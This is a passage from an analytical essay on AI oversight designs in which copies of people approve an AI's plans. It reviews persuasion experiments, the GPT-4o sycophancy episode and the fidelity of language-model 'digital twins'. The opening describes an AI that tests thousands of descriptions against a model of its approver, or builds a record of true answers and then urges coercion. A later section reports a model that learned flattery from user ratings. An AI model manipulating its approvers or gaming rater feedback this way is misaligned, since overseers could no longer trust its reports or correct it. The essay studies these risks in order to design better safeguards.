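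The reply is convincing unless the AI chooses its descriptions for their persuasive effect. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many messages and use the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose among drafts from a team of speechwriters. Suppose one description in 1,000 would persuade a copy that ought to refuse. An AI that tries 5,000 descriptions on a good model of that copy has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that works. Designers could forbid this testing, but the 2012 design relies on an AI that is very good at predicting what people will accept.

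An AI can also earn trust by being right. In another scenario from *The Friendly AI Game*, an AI only answers questions. After many true and useful answers, it tells people they have a duty to turn everyone into a machine for feeling happy. Most people believe it because of its record and force the rest to comply.

### How persuasive today's systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares today's AI systems with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, or £10 if they were randomly chosen online workers.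 The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved people, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
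| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it only matched the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

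In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. So the AI also changed what people did, though the stakes were very small.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations.

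These results fall far short of showing that some sequence of words could make anyone accept anything. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. But persuasion at that rate could decide a close vote. If 81% of copies already accepted a plan and the AI persuaded 48% of the rest, approval would just pass a 90% threshold. The plan would still fail if every copy had a veto.

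### The update that users liked

A system can also learn to please its judges without anyone telling it to persuade them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025).

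Changes that each look harmless can add up to a bad result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a small real example, an update that made a model more flattering. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the model to give more of the responses that users rated highly. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

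The update also passed something like a vote. A small group of users tried it before the release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. Giving each tester a veto would have stopped the release, but it would also have let any tester block a good update because of a vague feeling.

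OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In its longer account, it called its explanation of the causes an early assessment and didn't measure how much the ratings contributed. The account therefore supports the idea that a system can learn to exploit what people like, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is.

### Would a copy be harder to fool?

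An accurate copy of Fred would be as easy to persuade as Fred, and as fond of flattery. If Fred can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation, the copy couldn't either. If designers use the copy's ratings to train an AI, the AI can learn to please the copy the way GPT-4o learned to please its users.

Designers have more control over a copy's circumstances than over a living person's. They can limit how much the AI writes and how fast, and such limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But a plan that changes the whole world won't fit into a few short messages, and shortening it brings back the problem of missing details. The copy could instead read a long description slowly, with time to check each claim and consult advisers whom the AI doesn't control.

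Designers could also make the copy wait before it votes, since persuasion fades. Simulating a few months might take few resources. But the people in the experiments went back to their ordinary lives, where they met other opinions. A copy that spends those months alone with the AI's description might become more convinced.

The AI might also get more attempts with a copy than with a living person. If it can restart Fred's copy after every refusal, it can learn from each failed argument, while the copy remembers none of them. Designers could prevent this by recording every attempt and showing the record to the copy before it votes.

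A copy with decades to study and reflect should catch many false claims that an ordinary voter would miss. But it could still be swayed by a description made up only of true statements, chosen to win its approval. The experiments are weak evidence of how well such a copy would resist, because they tested ordinary people for 15 minutes against systems far weaker than the AI in these designs.

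## How faithfully a person's judgement can be copied

Every design that consults a copy of Fred assumes that the copy judges plans as he would. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, so researchers can't test the kind of copy mostly envisioned in the 2011 proposals. They can instead test language models that predict a particular person's answers from information about that person. These models are often called digital twins.

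A digital twin is a general-purpose model with a long note about Fred in its instructions, whereas a brain emulation would reproduce the processes in Fred's brain. We can therefore learn little from tests of twins about how well an emulation would work, but these tests are the best evidence about the copies that designers could build today.

### A thousand interviews

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported an early large test. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. To question someone's copy, the researchers gave a language model that person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate them.

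The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. People don't always answer the same question in the same way, so they answered everything again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time, while the copies matched their original answers 68.85% of the time. The copies were therefore

68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

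times as accurate as the people themselves. Copies that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. On similar measures based on correlation, the interview copies scored 0.80 for personality and 0.66 for games in which people made choices about real money.

A copy of Fred can score 0.85 while capturing less than 85% of what makes him different from other people. If 80% of people would say yes to a question, a program that always outputs yes is right for 80% of them without using any information about them.

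Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, examined this problem in another set of twins, based on the answers that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected for *Twin-2K-500* from about 2,000 Americans, each of whom answered more than 500 questions. In a reconstruction of the original accuracy test, the twins matched people's answers 89.0% as well as people matched their own. Predicting the average of the other participants' answers scored 92.6%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the twins, which were not given anyone's answers to the test questions. But it shows that a copy can score well without capturing much about the person it is meant to copy.

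### The Columbia tests

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Columbia University, invited the people behind these twins to take part in new studies. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports 19 studies with 1,784 people, comparing them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The table shows how the results depended on the information the model had about each person. Accuracy measures how close the twins' answers were to the people's, with 1 for an exact match. Correlation measures how well the model predicted who would give higher or lower answers than other people.

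| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the 500 answers were hardly any closer to their originals than twins given 14 demographic facts. The answers did help the model tell people apart, but the resulting correlation was weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it with the one between height and intelligence. The main results used GPT-4.1, and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

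Some of the twins' mistakes would matter a great deal if they had to approve an AI's plans. They accepted algorithmic hiring more readily than their originals and found targeted advertising less intrusive, so they might be too lenient towards a plan that gives more decisions to machines. They also tended to answer factual questions perfectly and made more rational choices than real people. That might make them better judges of some plans, but they would not judge as Fred would. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics, so a panel of them would represent some voters better than others.

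### Three kinds of accuracy

A copy may correctly predict a group's average answer, one person's answer, or someone's judgement on a question nobody has faced. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Of 52 studies that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, 35 checked only the group average. The Columbia twins did moderately well by this standard, since their averages were about as accurate as asking ten real people. That might be enough to find out whether most villagers would dislike a dam.

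Predicting one person is harder than predicting a group's average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural experiments with the Toubia twins. In one, which tested whether the wording of a choice changed people's decisions, the standardised effect was 0.76 for the humans and 0.94 for the twins, so the twins looked fairly realistic as a group. But after removing that average effect, the correlation between individual twins and the people they copied was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' average effect was in the opposite direction to the humans'.

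Ahn and colleagues explain why individuals are hard to predict by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer + general tendency + particular view + noise

Suppose the average support for a dam is 60 out of 100. Fred's answers tend to be 5 points higher than other people's, but his farm is by the river, which lowers his support for the dam by 40 points. Ignoring noise, his answer is 60 + 5 − 40 = 25. A model based only on the average and his general tendency predicts 65, which wrongly suggests that he supports the dam.

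People's particular views account for most of the lasting differences between them. When the participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation around the average persisted, with about 6 percentage points coming from general tendencies and about 55 from particular views. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the variation in particular views, but about a quarter on ten questions about support for policies. The higher figure is encouraging for approval designs, because accepting a plan is similar to supporting a policy, but the twins still missed most of what distinguishes one voter from another.

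Approval of an AI's plans also needs the third kind of accuracy. The plans that most need careful judgement may involve technologies or ways of life that no one has considered, so there are no past answers to learn from. Accuracy on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. Ahn and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on people's answers in 170 studies. It explained 7.6% of the differences between people in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies outside its training data. A model without this training explained 1.8% in those 40 studies.

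Well-known experiments can also make a twin look more human than it is. In a classic experiment on defaults, the Columbia twins strongly favoured the option that was already selected, as people do, but they did not show this effect in a newly designed experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classic result was in the model's training data.

Even a test of moral judgement usually stays close to known cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a test in which 132 people each made 40 choices about who should receive a kidney. A language model sees 20 of a person's choices and has to predict the other 20. A perfect score would show that the model could apply a person's pattern of choices to more patients, but not that it could predict what that person would think of compulsory mind uploading.

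Researchers can check how a copy of someone's judgement answers a new question only by asking the living person the same question. That person might need weeks of study to form an opinion, and the opinion might depend on who explained the question to them. Each check also shows only whether the copy was right about that one question.

### Too little disagreement

Simulated people usually differ from one another less than real people do. In the Columbia studies, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. In effect, each twin started from the model's usual answer and moved too little towards the real person's.

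Copies built from demographic facts alone can be even more alike. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared simulated and real American survey respondents on abortion and immigration. On one of these questions, GPT-4 and a large Llama model gave almost uniform answers within about 80% of the demographic groups. A model can match a group's majority view and still leave out nearly everyone in the group who disagrees.

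This can change the result of a vote. Suppose people's ratings of a plan follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and everyone who rates it above 50 accepts it. In the second row of the table, the copies' ratings have 63% of the human spread, the typical figure that Ahn and colleagues found in the Columbia data. In the third row, the copies also rate the plan 7 points higher than people do. This is the average size of the gap that Peng and colleagues measured, although the copies' ratings could equally be lower than people's.

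| Voters | Accept the plan | Rate it below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 69% | 2.3% |
| Copies with less variation | 79% | 0.08% |
| Copies with less variation that also favour the plan | 91% | 0.01% |

The last panel would meet a 90% approval threshold for a plan that nearly a third of real people would reject. Giving every copy a veto would also protect people less than it seems to, because most of the strong objectors have disappeared.

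### How many independent judges are there?

Copies that run on the same model can also make the same mistakes. Suppose that every copy's error has the same variance, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. Averaging n copies then reduces the error only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent judges would. That number, the effective sample size, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

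With 100 copies and r = 0.2, it is

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 / 20.8 ≈ 4.8

Adding more copies barely helps. With r = 0.2, a thousand copies count as 4.98 independent judges, and even eight billion can't count as more than 1/r, or 5. If 80% of people would accept a plan, a vote among 100 independent judges would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. A vote among 100 copies would be off by about 18 points, so the plan could easily pass a 90% threshold by mistake.

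If Fred and Steve would both refuse a plan, accurate copies of them should both refuse it, so agreement between copies isn't an error in itself. The formula applies only to the copies' mistakes, and nobody knows how strongly those mistakes would correlate when copies of people judged an AI's plans.

Several studies have measured how strongly language models' judgements of text correlate when the models aren't imitating particular people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of models checked labels for online shopping.

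| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges based on five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through shared errors. Human annotators also shared some mistakes, but as a group they had effective sizes between 4.0 and 5.8 in Kohli's three main tests.

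Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Their three most advanced judges had an effective number of only 1.4, but were right more often than the larger panels on one of the two tests because each judge was very good. A few excellent copies might therefore be better than many poor ones, though they would still give little protection against a mistake they all made.

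Models that imitate people have similar problems. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) used six models from four families to predict answers to 60 survey questions in 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, so averaging all six removed only 42% of that variance, about as much as averaging 1.7 independent models would (1/0.58 ≈ 1.7). Telling models to imitate humans may make them more alike. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), this instruction reduced the variance between models' answers to psychological questionnaires by about 61%.

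### Better information about each person

Richer information can make copies more individual. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 both the interviews and people's survey answers. Among 200 of the participants, these copies' answers matched the originals' 73% of the time and matched those of a copy given no information about the person 64% of the time. Copies given only demographic facts were closer to the uninformed copy, matching it 75% of the time and their originals 61% of the time. The richer copies' answers also had 87% of the spread found in the human answers, up from 70%.

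This is evidence against the view that every twin is little more than the model's usual answer. But the result seems to depend on whether the information covers the question. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave the model grounds to infer the answers to another four in ten. On the economic games, none of the copies that worked from written information predicted people's choices better than the average choice did. Fred's account of his values may therefore be a poor guide to what he does when he has something to lose.

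Training the model on human answers can restore the variation between people without making each copy more like its own person. Ahn and colleagues found that it raised the spread of the Columbia twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the trained twins captured less of people's particular views than before. A panel of such copies might contain a realistic number of objectors, but Fred's copy could object in place of Steve's. A rule that gives extra weight to the people a plan affects would then give that weight to the wrong views.

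Designers could also build copies on several models. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective size of a panel of six advanced models from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five weaker ones. Such a panel is better than 11 versions of one model, but the gain is modest, and weaker models might be worse at understanding a complicated plan.

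### Checks against the living person

Human answers can correct some of the mistakes that models share. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five other countries. The average error fell from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred human answers could greatly improve most models' group averages, but did little to show which individuals differed from those averages. An approval design could use this method to correct a panel whose judgements generally favoured technology too much, provided that real people had already judged similar plans.

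Zerhoudi also tried sending doubtful cases to humans. The models predicted how far two countries would differ on a question, and the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most went to people. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, the share of wrong predictions fell only from 64% to 55%. This method misses mistakes that all the models make, because it selects cases by how much the models disagree.

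The living Fred should therefore also check some plans on which the copies agree. If he judges 300 randomly chosen plans and agrees with his copy every time, designers can be about 95% confident that the copy misjudges fewer than 1% of such plans. But an AI that searches for plans that will win approval tends to pick overrated ones, so Fred also has to check plans that the AI is about to carry out.

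For the most important plans, designers could require the living Fred's approval as well as the copy's. The copy would then only screen out plans he would obviously refuse, which would save him time. He could still refuse a plan the copy wrongly accepted, but he would never hear of a good plan it wrongly rejected unless he sometimes looked through the rejected ones.
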